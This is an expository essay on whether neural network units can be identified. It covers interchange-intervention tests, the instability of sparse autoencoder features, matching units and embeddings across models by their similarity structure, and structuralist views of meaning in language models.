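| 0, 1 | 0.6 | different |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | different |
| 1, 1 | 0.2 | same |

Someone proposes that the network works like a program that stores a and then compares it with b. To test this, the experimenter takes (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source. If the program receives a from the source and keeps b from the base, both bits are 1, so it should answer "same".

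An unrestricted mapping can be a look-up table. The table lists 0.6 (the base) as (0, 1) and 0.7 (the source) as (1, 0). Combining the source's a with the base's b gives (1, 1), which the table lists as 0.2. When 0.2 is put into the network, the network outputs "same". The table also gives the predicted output for every other pair of inputs, so the proposal's interchange accuracy is 100%.

But a different table would give 100% for a program that stores b, and another would give 100% for a program that stores whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are. Exchanges in that last program can produce impossible combinations, such as "both bits are 1, but neither is 1". The table assigns these combinations any number on the correct side of 0.5.

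The example relies on two properties that the proof also assumes. First, every input leaves a different activation, so the table can be used to identify the input. Second, the later part of the network can produce every answer the program might require, given the right activation. Large networks can easily have both properties without computing anything like the proposed program. In the example, the later part of the network never uses the difference between 0.6 and 0.7.

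Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect-object task. Their mappings still reached 100% interchange accuracy on it. A flexible enough mapping can therefore score perfectly even on a network that has learned nothing.

### What a restriction achieves

Restricting the mapping allows the test to reject wrong proposals again. Suppose the experimenter may only copy the hidden number unchanged. Copying 0.7 into the run on (0, 1) leaves the answer at "different", but the program that stores *a* predicts "same", so the test correctly rejects the proposal.

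However, a restriction is also a hypothesis about the network. Searching for directions assumes that the network stores variables along directions, so a variable stored on a curve could fail the test even if the network used it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because causal abstraction gives no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in return for a higher score. For example, the nonlinear variants of DAS in the 2025 competition scored higher, but their higher scores may come partly from the method itself.

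One way to check whether a unit is real is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the score is just as high there, it reflects the power of the search. Testing on new inputs also helps, because a look-up table has no entries for them. But with enough training examples, a flexible mapping could learn the program itself and apply it to new inputs, so the comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

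A restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They tested two common strategies, which were to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, or to start with a program and look for a place where the network might run it.

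Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several programs matched the same network, and one program could match different parts of it. These networks were tiny, and the counts could differ for a large model. But a larger network has more possible parts and mappings, so there is little reason to expect size alone to remove the problem.

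Another network for comparing two bits shows how two explanations can survive even if the experimenter may exchange only directions. Let the two neurons be:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

The network outputs "different" if h₁ + h₂ is above 0.5. In one explanation, there are two units: neuron 1 stores "a but not b", neuron 2 stores "b but not a", and the network outputs "different" if either is on. In the other, there is one unit, the direction (1, 1), which stores whether the bits differ.

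Both explanations pass every exchange. For example, with base input (0, 1) and source (1, 0), copying neuron 1 gives (1, 1), so the network still answers "different", as the first explanation predicts. With base input (0, 0) and the same source, copying the component along (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), and the answer changes from "same" to "different", as the second explanation predicts.

The single unit can reasonably be treated here as a summary of the other two, so the explanations aren't rivals. But the number of units then depends on how much detail the explanation should keep. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the available ones predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. This is close to Chao's view of phonemes. If uniqueness does matter, they say, the field needs stricter criteria.

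### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Sparse autoencoders also have this problem, even though nobody proposes a program in advance. Which units appear depends on the dictionary size, which an experimenter chooses, and on the random weights from which training starts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as a unique and complete list of elements that can't be broken down further. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, then inserted features from a larger autoencoder's dictionary into a smaller one's. The smaller autoencoder reconstructs the activations better when the added feature captures something new. A feature that duplicates one already in the smaller dictionary has to replace it instead of being added.

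Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, that about a third of the features in the larger dictionary were absent from the smaller one. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the directions of the dictionary features and found that many features could be broken down into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, separated into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

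A larger dictionary can therefore divide the same material more finely, much as a detailed phonetic transcription uses separate symbols for the p in "pin" and the p in "spin" while ordinary spelling uses one. Neither is wrong, but counting the symbols in either wouldn't settle how many phonemes English has.

Lin and Liu draw a stronger conclusion, arguing that if there is no canonical set of directions, the autoencoder's choice is arbitrary up to a rotation, and attributing behaviour to individual dictionary features is unjustified. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Two randomly rotated sets of directions would have almost nothing in common, whereas most features in the larger dictionary did have counterparts in the smaller one. An exchange can also show that changing a particular feature affects the output, whether or not the feature is canonical. The results do, however,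 undermine the claim that such a feature is one of the model's basic elements.

Differences between dictionaries of the same size are harder to explain as different levels of detail. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In one test on Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Features also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the features, was more consistent across seeds than a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

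Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A single feature, such as Brinkmann and colleagues' shared feature for grammatical gender, would therefore be better evidence for a unit if it reappeared in dictionaries trained from other seeds.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about stability. They measured consistency by pairing the features from two runs and averaging the pairs' similarity, where 1 means that the directions match perfectly. They reached 0.80 on activations from a language model by choosing the autoencoder's design carefully. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% above, because the average can be high even if many pairs match only roughly. Consistency alone also doesn't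 show that a feature is a unit, because two runs could both find a combined feature, such as "a and b together", that the network never uses as one element.

### Bringing the contrast back

Training the autoencoder on contrasts can also make the result more nearly unique. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability needs the language of causal inference, describes sparse shift autoencoders as an example. These learn from pairs of inputs that differ in one or more properties. If the method's assumptions hold, it can recover the properties that vary between the inputs, up to their order and scale. Two successful runs might therefore list the properties in a different order or measure them on different scales, but both would find the same properties.

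The result depends on which pairs are used. If a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them and will find some combination of the two. A linguist who knew only "pin" and "bin" would have a similar problem with voicing and aspiration. In either case, a pair that changes one property without the other would solve the problem, if one exists.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't reveal the difference, but holding a magnet to them does. In the example with two neurons and a single combined unit, the two explanations are in the same equivalence class if the experimenter can observe only the final answer. A later layer that responded differently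 to neuron 1 and neuron 2 would distinguish the two explanations.

### What a study needs to state

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers should specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow and the explanations they can't distinguish. For a speech model, the quantity might be how much an exchange of values changes the difference between the scores for "pin" and "bin". The allowed interventions might be limited to replacing the value along one direction with values from other recordings of the same speaker. The researchers would then have to state which other directions could have given the same result.

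For the most common kinds of claim, passing the test does not show that a unit is unique. When a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well, this shows that its dictionary describes them, but not that the dictionary is unique. An ablation experiment on a circuit can show that this particular ablation changes the output on the tested prompts. More evidence is needed to show that the circuit is the only place where the model produces the behaviour.

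Lin and Liu make a similar proposal, which they summarise as "validation is not identification". They argue that a high score shows what changed in an experiment, while the assumptions explain why that change supports one mechanism over another. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the measured output reflects the property of interest. For sparse autoencoders, the assumptions include that each dictionary feature represents one concept and can't be divided further.

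They want papers to state such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. Economists already expect this of causal claims. Stating an assumption lets readers see, for example, that a finding by Leask and colleagues is relevant to an earlier claim about a dictionary feature, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

Their evidence that researchers neglect this is limited. They chose ten papers deliberately, and a single coder assessed them. None had a separate section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and another three did so partially. In an audit of 30 papers, two coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on assumptions, but an abstract would rarely contain one. The coders agreed on how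 well a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

A study should list its choice of mapping among its assumptions, because the same accuracy means different things for a single neuron, a rotation and an unrestricted function. It should also report how the same procedure performs on a random subspace, as Muratore and Mathis did, and on a network with random weights. Without these baselines, readers can't tell how much of a score comes from the proposed unit. Joshi and colleagues note that even automatically written descriptions of dictionary features can score highly on random structure.

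A baseline of this kind doesn't show that a unit is specific; that requires invariance checks. If training rewards a subspace for leaving a city's language unchanged, passing a check that uses other questions about language is weaker evidence of specificity than passing one on an attribute that wasn't used in training.

### New names and new wording

The choice of held-back inputs also matters. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with new names, new content words and reworded prompts. The original experiments, which used 16 names, seven places and seven objects, identified the same main attention heads as Wang and colleagues had. One of these, head 9 in layer 9, had a normalised effect of 1.02 by itself, and its effect was still 0.96 on the reworded prompts.

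Dictionary features were less reliable. Munigety found features that responded much more strongly to one name than to others. Ablating one of them reduced the logit difference by about 0.7, compared with an average of 3.73 for the unmodified model. But ablating 15 of them together left the model correct on 98% of the prompts, so it didn't need them for the task. More selective features tended to have less causal effect on the output (correlation −0.56).

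When Munigety changed the inputs, the features' effects on the output weakened considerably, even where the features still responded to the names as before. Checking only whether a feature was still active would have missed this. The study used one small model and an autoencoder trained on a narrow range of inputs, so an autoencoder trained on more varied text might do better. Still, the result shows why experimenters need to repeat the exchanges on new inputs, not just record activity again.

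Trying a unit on new names is a weaker test than trying it on new sentence structures. Muratore and Mathis's subspace for the position of an answer, for example, worked with unfamiliar letters as labels but often failed when the base question used digits. A claim about a unit should therefore state the range of inputs it covers.

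## Can a unit be recognised from its relations alone?

In an exchange test, the experimenter knows which neuron or direction to replace. If units consist only of their relations to one another, a harder test might also work, in which the experimenter removes every label and tries to identify each unit using only the similarities between them.

A table of these similarities is a Gram matrix. Here they are cosine similarities, one for each pair of units, so three units have three similarities and ten units have 45.

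### Two small tables

Suppose there are three units, A, B and C, with one of these sets of similarities:

| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second case | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Someone now shuffles the units and renames them X, Y and Z. In the first case, the new table might give 0.1 for X and Y, 0.8 for X and Z, and 0.3 for Y and Z. Only Z belongs to both the 0.8 pair and the 0.3 pair, so Z must be A. It follows that X is B and Y is C.

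In the second case, C can be identified as the unit outside the 0.8 pair, but A and B can't be told apart because swapping them gives the same table. In general, a Gram matrix identifies every unit only if no relabelling leaves it unchanged. Two units on their own always fail this condition because they have only one similarity between them.

Even in the first case, the table identifies only a position, such as "the unit that belongs to the two closest pairs". Calling that unit A requires a labelled copy of the table or some other key. Similarities also vary between real networks. If A and C had a similarity of 0.31 and B and C had 0.29, a variation of 0.05 between networks would make A and B as hard to tell apart as if the two similarities were equal.

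### Rotating the space

A Gram matrix can distinguish the units without showing where they lie in the activation space. Let one unit be (1, 0) and another (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and their similarity is still 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

The same holds for any rotation R and any two units u and v:

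(Ru) · (Rv) = u · (RᵀRv) = u · v

Rᵀ reverses the rotation R, so RᵀR leaves v unchanged. A quarter turn moves the first unit from neuron 1 alone to neuron 2 alone without changing the table of relations. Relations can therefore identify the items in a set without fixing any axes. The table is also built from a given list of units, so we can't use it to choose between competing ways of dividing the activations.

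### Shuffled digits

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to identify neurons from their relations alone. The motivation comes from the study of consciousness. A string of bits can be an image or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it, but a brain state of seeing red can't equally well be one of seeing green. Lässig suggests that relations might determine what such a state represents, and tested the idea on small networks without claiming that the networks are conscious.

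The networks classified MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each had 784 input neurons (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and ten output neurons (one per digit). Each output neuron has 50 incoming weights, and Lässig compared two output neurons by the cosine similarity of these weights, so this table describes connections rather than activations.

There were 1,000 networks of each of three kinds: untrained networks, networks with standard training, and networks trained with dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, here 20% of those in the hidden layers. The matching worked like this:

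1. Average the Gram matrices of five networks whose output neurons have labels. This gives a reference table.
2. Take another network and shuffle its output neurons.
3. Try all 10! = 3,628,800 orders of these neurons, and measure how far each resulting table is from the reference.
4. Choose the closest order and read the digits off the reference.

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all entries:

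distance = √Σ(reference entry − test entry)²

For example, if the first case above is the reference, a test network might have similarities of 0.75, 0.35 and 0.15 in the correct order. Each differs from the reference by 0.05. Every pair appears twice in the full table, so the distance is √(6 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.12. Swapping A and B changes the differences to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, and raises the distance to about 0.42.

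In the ten test networks trained with dropout, this search identified every output neuron. It identified 38% in networks with standard training and 10% in untrained networks, the latter no better than a random order. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so this difference did not show in their accuracy.

The 38% average has a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The search must therefore have identified most of the neurons in some networks and hardly any in others. Lässig also plotted the distances for one network of each kind. The correct order was clearly closer to the reference than any other in the network trained with dropout, but only slightly closer than many wrong orders in the network with standard training.

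Lässig's explanation is that dropout stops a network from relying on single neurons. Output neurons for similar digits then have to use overlapping sets of hidden neurons, and so end up with similar weights. This would make the pattern of similarities depend more on the digits and less on the network's random starting weights.

### Which relations matter

Lässig also trained a decoder network to identify one output neuron from the shuffled table without searching through all the orders. It learned from 800 networks and classified neurons from 200 others. Its accuracy was about 75% for networks trained with dropout, 25% for those with standard training and 10% for untrained ones.

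Accuracy fell substantially when the decoder received only the target neuron's similarities and not those between the other neurons. This makes sense because the similarities have no labels. Suppose that 4 is close only to 9, and 3 is close only to 8. The neurons for 4 and 3 would then each have one high similarity and eight low ones. To tell them apart, the decoder would need the similarities of 9 and 8 to the remaining digits.

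The decoder was also tested on smaller sets of output neurons. With two neurons it was right 50% of the time, as the symmetry of a two-unit table requires. With five it was right 79.1% of the time, and with ten 73.6%. Lässig points out that the last figure is 7.36 times the chance level and concludes that richer relations reduce ambiguity. But the highest possible multiple also rises with the number of neurons, from 5 with five neurons to 10 with ten.

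Lässig's own measure of ambiguity allows a fairer comparison. It uses entropy, the uncertainty about a neuron's label, measured in bits. Ten equally likely labels give 3.32 bits of uncertainty and five give 2.32. The score is the share of this uncertainty that the table removes. For accuracy A and K possible labels, it is at least:

1 − [h(1 − A) + (1 − A) log₂(K − 1)] / log₂K

where h(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For the exhaustive search, this gives 1.0 for networks with dropout and 0.12 for standard ones. For the decoder, it gives about 0.50 with five neurons and about 0.50 with ten. So the larger table provided more information in total, but this calculation doesn't show that it removed a larger share of the ambiguity.

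### Pixels

The input neurons were a harder case because their 784! possible orders are too many to search. Lässig trained a decoder to predict how far a neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, using only the similarities between the input neurons' outgoing weights. It accounted for 84% of the variation in distance in standard networks (R² = 0.844) and 70% in networks with dropout, compared with roughly none in untrained networks. As before, the decoder did better with the full table of similarities than with only the target neuron's own. This time, however, the results were better for standard networks than for those with dropout, and Lässig leaves the reason open.

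A pixel's distance from the centre gives much less information than its position. At least four pixels share every distance, since turning the image by 90 degrees moves each pixel without changing its distance from the centre. Part of the result may also arise because the edges of MNIST images are nearly always blank, so training barely changes the weights from those pixels. A decoder could learn that neurons with random-looking weights lie near the edge, without recovering anything else about the layout of the image.

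### What the digits establish

The result for dropout is striking, but it rests on ten test networks and one small task. A search that failed on one in four such networks would still succeed on all ten about 6% of the time. But the method also worked well when the reference and test networks had different hidden layers, so the pattern isn't limited to one architecture.

The more basic limit is that the search depends on labelled reference networks. If someone had exchanged the labels "4" and "7" in all five reference networks, the search would have exchanged them in every test network too. Lässig replies to a similar objection that the decoder discovers a structure already in the network, unlike a program that imposes a file format on a string of bits. The structure is in the network, but the labels still come from outside it. The experiment therefore shows that separately trained networks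 share a stable pattern in which each digit has its own place, but not that anyone could read the digits from one network without labelled references.

Lässig accepts that the method assumes some context, such as which dataset the network learned, but regards this as a practical limit. A decoder could classify networks by whether they had learned digits or items of clothing, using only their shuffled output neurons, with 99.8% accuracy for networks trained with dropout and 84.3% for those given standard training. But the decoder had been trained on labelled examples of both datasets and only had to choose between them, so it also relied on outside information.

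### Words in two languages

Researchers have applied the same idea to much larger sets, often without any labelled pairs. Most of these experiments match words, texts or images rather than neurons. But enough matched items determine a rotation from one space to the other, which could map a direction found in one model to its counterpart in the other.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, worked with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model learns from the contexts in which words occur. They used separate embeddings for each language, with 300 numbers per word, and looked for a rotation that would place each word near its translation. A rotation leaves the similarities within a language unchanged, so it will succeed only to the extent that the two languages have similar Gram matrices. The method had four steps:

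1. Train a rotation together with a second network that tries to tell rotated words of one language from words of the other. Adjust the rotation until the second network can no longer tell them apart.
2. Take frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, and treat them as a provisional dictionary.
3. Calculate the rotation that best fits this dictionary. The last two steps can be repeated.
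4. Translate each word by finding its nearest neighbour in the other language, with a correction for words that are close to everything.

The correction doubles the similarity between two words and subtracts each word's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.70 to the source word and an average of 0.60, while another has 0.65 and 0.40. The source word's average is the same for both, so it doesn't affect their order. Without it, the candidates score 1.40 − 0.60 = 0.80 and 1.30 − 0.40 = 0.90, so the second ranks higher.

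The table shows how often, in per cent, the top choice among 200,000 words was a correct translation. For comparison, the last column gives the result when the rotation was calculated from a dictionary of 5,000 words.

| From English into | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| French | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 44.0 | 51.7 |
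| Chinese | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 28.2 | 29.3 |

The embeddings had more in common than relations. All were trained by the same method on Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same subjects. Conneau and colleagues also used word frequency to build the provisional dictionary and in the first step, where the second network received only the 50,000 most frequent words. The choice of text greatly affected accuracy. When they replaced general web text with Wikipedia and also changed the training method, English-to-Italian accuracy with a dictionary rose by 18.8 points. They attribute only about two of those points to the training method.

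### Where translation failed

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the method on other languages. It also tested a version that skipped the first step and started from words spelled identically in both languages.

| From English into | No starting pairs | Identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
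| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.07 | 43.0 |
| Finnish | 0.09 | 28.0 |
| Estonian | 0.00 | 31.5 |

A much larger collection of Finnish text didn't help. The method did work between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, with 29.6% accuracy. It performed much worse when the two sets of embeddings came from different kinds of text or different training methods, so its success depended partly on what the embeddings shared besides relations.

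Even closely related languages don't have identical patterns of relations between words. Søgaard and colleagues linked each of the ten most frequent English words to its nearest neighbours, did the same with the German translations, and got different links. When they repeated this with ten samples of common English nouns and their Spanish translations, the links matched exactly in only one sample. One reason may be that languages divide meanings between words differently. For example, French "mouton" means both "sheep" and "mutton". Word translation therefore relies on an approximate match over thousands of words.

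The zeros for Greek, Finnish and Estonian seem to have arisen because the search missed a solution that the relations could support. In about one run in ten, the method did roughly as well on these languages as on Turkish, still without any starting pairs. The identically spelled words also led to a useful rotation.

Later results fit this reading. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) report in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* that earlier methods scored 0% on many distant language pairs, such as English and Japanese. They reached between 14% and 56% for Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai by changing how the search reduces the number of dimensions.

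*A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes another way to begin, which builds the first dictionary directly from the similarities. The method compares the distribution of each word's similarities to all the other words in its language. This is close to giving Lässig's decoder only the target's own similarities, which wasn't enough for good accuracy with ten digits. With thousands of words, though, it can supply a rough dictionary to improve on.

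Differences between the languages still matter. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2022) measured how much the shape of each language's embeddings differs from that of the English embeddings. On one scale, where 0 is a perfect match, French scored 0.17 and Spanish 0.21, compared with 0.55 for Japanese and 0.68 for Estonian. Translation tended to be worse for languages further from English, even when the methods started from some known word pairs.

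### Texts in two models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whole passages rather than words. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which search engines use to find related texts. Different models produce incompatible embeddings. Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings into another's without needing any passage embedded by both.

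For each pair of models, they trained small networks to convert both kinds of embedding into a common form and back. As in word translation, they trained other networks to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. They also required that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back recover the original, and that translation preserve the similarities between embeddings, which amounts to comparing Gram matrices directly.

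The test of vec2vec was to translate a passage's embedding from one model to another and check whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the second model belonged to the same passage. Some of the models, such as GTE and E5, had the same underlying architecture, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs provide little evidence about whether labels can be recovered from relations. Between models with different architectures, untranslated embeddings did no better than chance, but vec2vec found the right passage in 82% to 100% of cases.

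In one of these pairs, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the round trip, the comparison in the common form, or the requirement to preserve similarities. Preserving similarities was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Accuracy also fell with less data, from 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the first model to 1% with 10,000.

The two sets of embeddings still shared a good deal of information. Both models embedded English passages from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. No passage appeared in both training sets, but the sets covered the same topics in about the same proportions. A method that matches whole clouds of points can use those proportions as well as the similarities. Jha and colleagues also trained each translator from several random starts and kept the best one.

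The translators worked less well on unfamiliar material. Accuracy between different architectures was 53% to 100% on tweets but 1% to 60% on medical records. Results were also weaker with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Translation from other models into CLIP's space found the right passage at most 35% of the time, and translation out of it at most 72%. These tests used CLIP's embeddings of text, so they don't show whether the method could match texts to images.

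### Images and text

Matching an image model to a language model is a stricter test, because the two share neither an architecture nor a type of input. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) reported that the relations between concepts provide a strong signal for matching, though matching works poorly with very few concepts. Adding a third system, based on audio, improved the matching.

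Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with ten classes of object, such as cats and aeroplanes. They averaged an image model's embeddings over all the pictures in a class and a language model's embeddings over several descriptions of it. They then searched for the order of the classes that minimised this sum over all pairs:

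Σ(distance between two classes in images − distance between the same classes in text)²

This is nearly the same as Lässig's search, but it uses distances instead of similarities and a language model instead of the labelled reference. DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, gave the best results. It matched up to 80% of the classes correctly in one collection of pictures and 100% in another, where a random order would average 10%.

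The search had to find the best order, not just a good one. In a comparison where the best order was 100% correct, two standard approximations averaged only 34% and 38%. This may also help explain some failures in word translation.

For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to select classes whose distances agreed well between the two models. The search then worked best with fewer than 40 classes. These results show that such sets exist, but not that someone could have found them without knowing the pairing.

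Besides relations, the matching used the same list of classes on both sides and labels showing which pictures to average together. In another test, ten automatic clusters of pictures replaced the labelled classes. The best combination of models classified 51% of the pictures correctly, and the others between 27% and 45%. This version still required knowing which ten class names to match.

Some of the agreement between images and text may not come from learning. Schnaus and colleagues found that even raw pixels and image networks with random weights agreed better with the text when the images and text were correctly paired than when the pairs were shuffled. This agreement was weaker than for trained networks. They suggest that it arises because pictures of related things tend to look alike, as when animals appear against green landscapes.

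### Matching individual images

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026) needs neither the class averages nor the shared list. Its method, GeoWarP, receives a set of image embeddings and a set of caption embeddings, and no caption describes any of the images. It groups each set into 30 clusters and matches the cluster centres by their similarities. It repeats this on different samples and combines the results to guess which images and captions go together. It then alternates between calculating the best rotation for the current guesses and revising them.

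They tested all 21 combinations of seven image models and three language models on photographs of everyday scenes. They scored each rotation by the share of wrong captions that were closer to an image than the right one. The average was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for the earlier method *mini-vec2vec* (2025) and 0.5 for chance. Among 10,000 captions, that would put about 1,540 wrong ones ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006, or about six captions.

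GeoWarP recovers broad subject matter but not individual matches. It assigned pictures to the correct one of ten classes 47% of the time. In the main test, the images and captions came from the same collection, so they probably covered similar scenes in similar proportions. GeoWarP still found a coarse match when they came from different collections, which removes this possible source of shared information.

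*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict the embedding of one input from that of a related input, such as another view of the same scene. In an idealised model, the paper proves that networks trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same embedding up to a rotation if the training pairs relate the same states of the world for every network and the best solution is unique apart from rotation. If the pairs differ between networks, the size of that difference limits how far apart the embeddings can be.

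Embeddings that differ only by a rotation have identical Gram matrices, so a symmetry could still leave some items interchangeable. The condition on training pairs also requires the networks to share substantial information. If one network learned from neighbouring frames of a video and another from neighbouring sentences of a book about the same events, their pairs would connect different things, and the proof would not guarantee an exact match.

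## Do learned units have any content besides their relations?

Matching experiments show that relations can often identify an item, given enough items and some outside key. Several writers on language go further and claim that a unit has no content apart from its relations. They cite language models as evidence, because these models learn from text alone. In philosophy, holism is the broader view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to the other words in the language.

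### Similar words keep each other out

*Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?* (Gastaldi, 2021) begins with how programs used to represent words. In a vocabulary of three million words, each word was a list of three million numbers, all 0 except for a 1 marking the word's place in the vocabulary. Any two such lists are perpendicular, so they contain no information about how the words are related. In 2013, researchers at Google released word2vec, which learns an embedding for each word, typically a list of 300 numbers, by predicting words from their contexts or contexts from words.

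Gastaldi argues that words with similar meanings can replace each other in the same contexts, contrary to the common explanation that they occur together. In "The day she came to your house in Paris", "your" fills a place that "my" could have filled, and only one of them can appear there. "My" and "house" often occur together, but their cosine similarity is only 0.04. In a large collection of American English, "my" appeared in 8,665 of the 316,928 contexts around "house", while "bungalow", which is much more similar to "house", appeared in three.

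Words become similar by sharing contexts, as in this invented example from Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. The numbers show how often each word occurs near three others:

| | Near "paws" | Near "bark" | Near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

The cosine similarity is 0.61 between "cat" and "dog" but 0.06 between "cat" and "bird". The calculation doesn't require "cat" and "dog" ever to appear in the same sentence, so the similarity is paradigmatic in Saussure's terms.

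Similarity between contexts also needs an explanation, because two words can be similar without sharing any exact context. Gastaldi treats a context as an expression with a gap, such as "( ) house", and a term as something that fills the gap. Terms are similar if they fill similar contexts, and contexts are similar if similar terms fill them. Gastaldi regards this circularity as a property of language. Adjectives and nouns, for example, are each partly defined by combining with the other. If that is right, nobody could state a word's content before knowing the rest of the system.

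### Units as types

In *The calculus of language*, Gastaldi and Pellissier (2021) extend this reasoning to linguistic units in general. They share the structuralist view that units result from a system of oppositions, and propose treating a paradigm as a type in the logician's sense, defined by how its members interact with other expressions.

A simplified version of the idea has two steps:

1. Start with "boy" and collect the contexts in which it makes a sentence, such as "The is old" and "I saw the".
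2. Collect every word that makes a sentence in all of those contexts. "Girl" and "sky" qualify, but "from" does not.

Repeating the steps with the enlarged set of words changes nothing, because the words and the contexts now determine each other. *The Logic of Language* (Gastaldi and Pellissier, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, emphasises that this joins classification (which words belong together) with dependency (what they combine with), which others tend to study separately.

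The construction requires information about which combinations succeed, which has to come from speakers or a collection of their texts, but it doesn't require anyone to know what "boy" means. The type groups "boy" with "sky", so it captures only part of a word's content. Gastaldi and Pellissier call this part syntactic content and distinguish it from at least two others.

### Language without reference

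The literary scholar Leif Weatherby applies these ideas to language models in *Language Machines* (2025). In an interview with Manley, he argues that the whole system of signs determines meaning, and that the system produces reference to things in the world rather than being built from it. His evidence is that a language model compresses vast amounts of text into its weights and then writes prose that nobody can reliably distinguish from a person's. He concludes that training has captured the essence of language, which therefore can't be reference or a speaker's intention. He also adopts Saussure's view that a word's value has "no positive content", and likens it to Marx's account of the value of commodities.

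Weatherby's central claim in *Language Machines* is that language and the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, work by common processes. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, describes this claim as more than an analogy. According to *Computation and its Connotations*, on the philosophy blog deontologistics, networks trained on the same text from different random starting weights tend to place words in different positions but in the same positions relative to each other.

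This is good evidence that relations between words are enough to produce fluent text, but weaker evidence that meaning consists of those relations, because the people who wrote the training text were writing about things in the world. "Dog" occurs near "bark" partly because dogs bark. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that meanings may determine how people use words, in which case a model works backwards from use to meaning.

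Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, distinguishes two readings of the idea behind word embeddings. The weaker reading is that a word's meaning correlates with its pattern of use, and the stronger is that its meaning is that pattern. The model and its numbers would be the same on either reading, so a model's success isn't evidence for one over the other.

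### Are meanings made of parts?

Sparse autoencoders present a different difficulty for the structuralist, because people can interpret many dictionary features one at a time. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains why this might count against holism. If the activation for "king" is a sum of features for "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of a family", the word seems to get its meaning from those features and not from its closeness to "queen" and "prince". Context could then change a word's meaning by adding or removing features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly".

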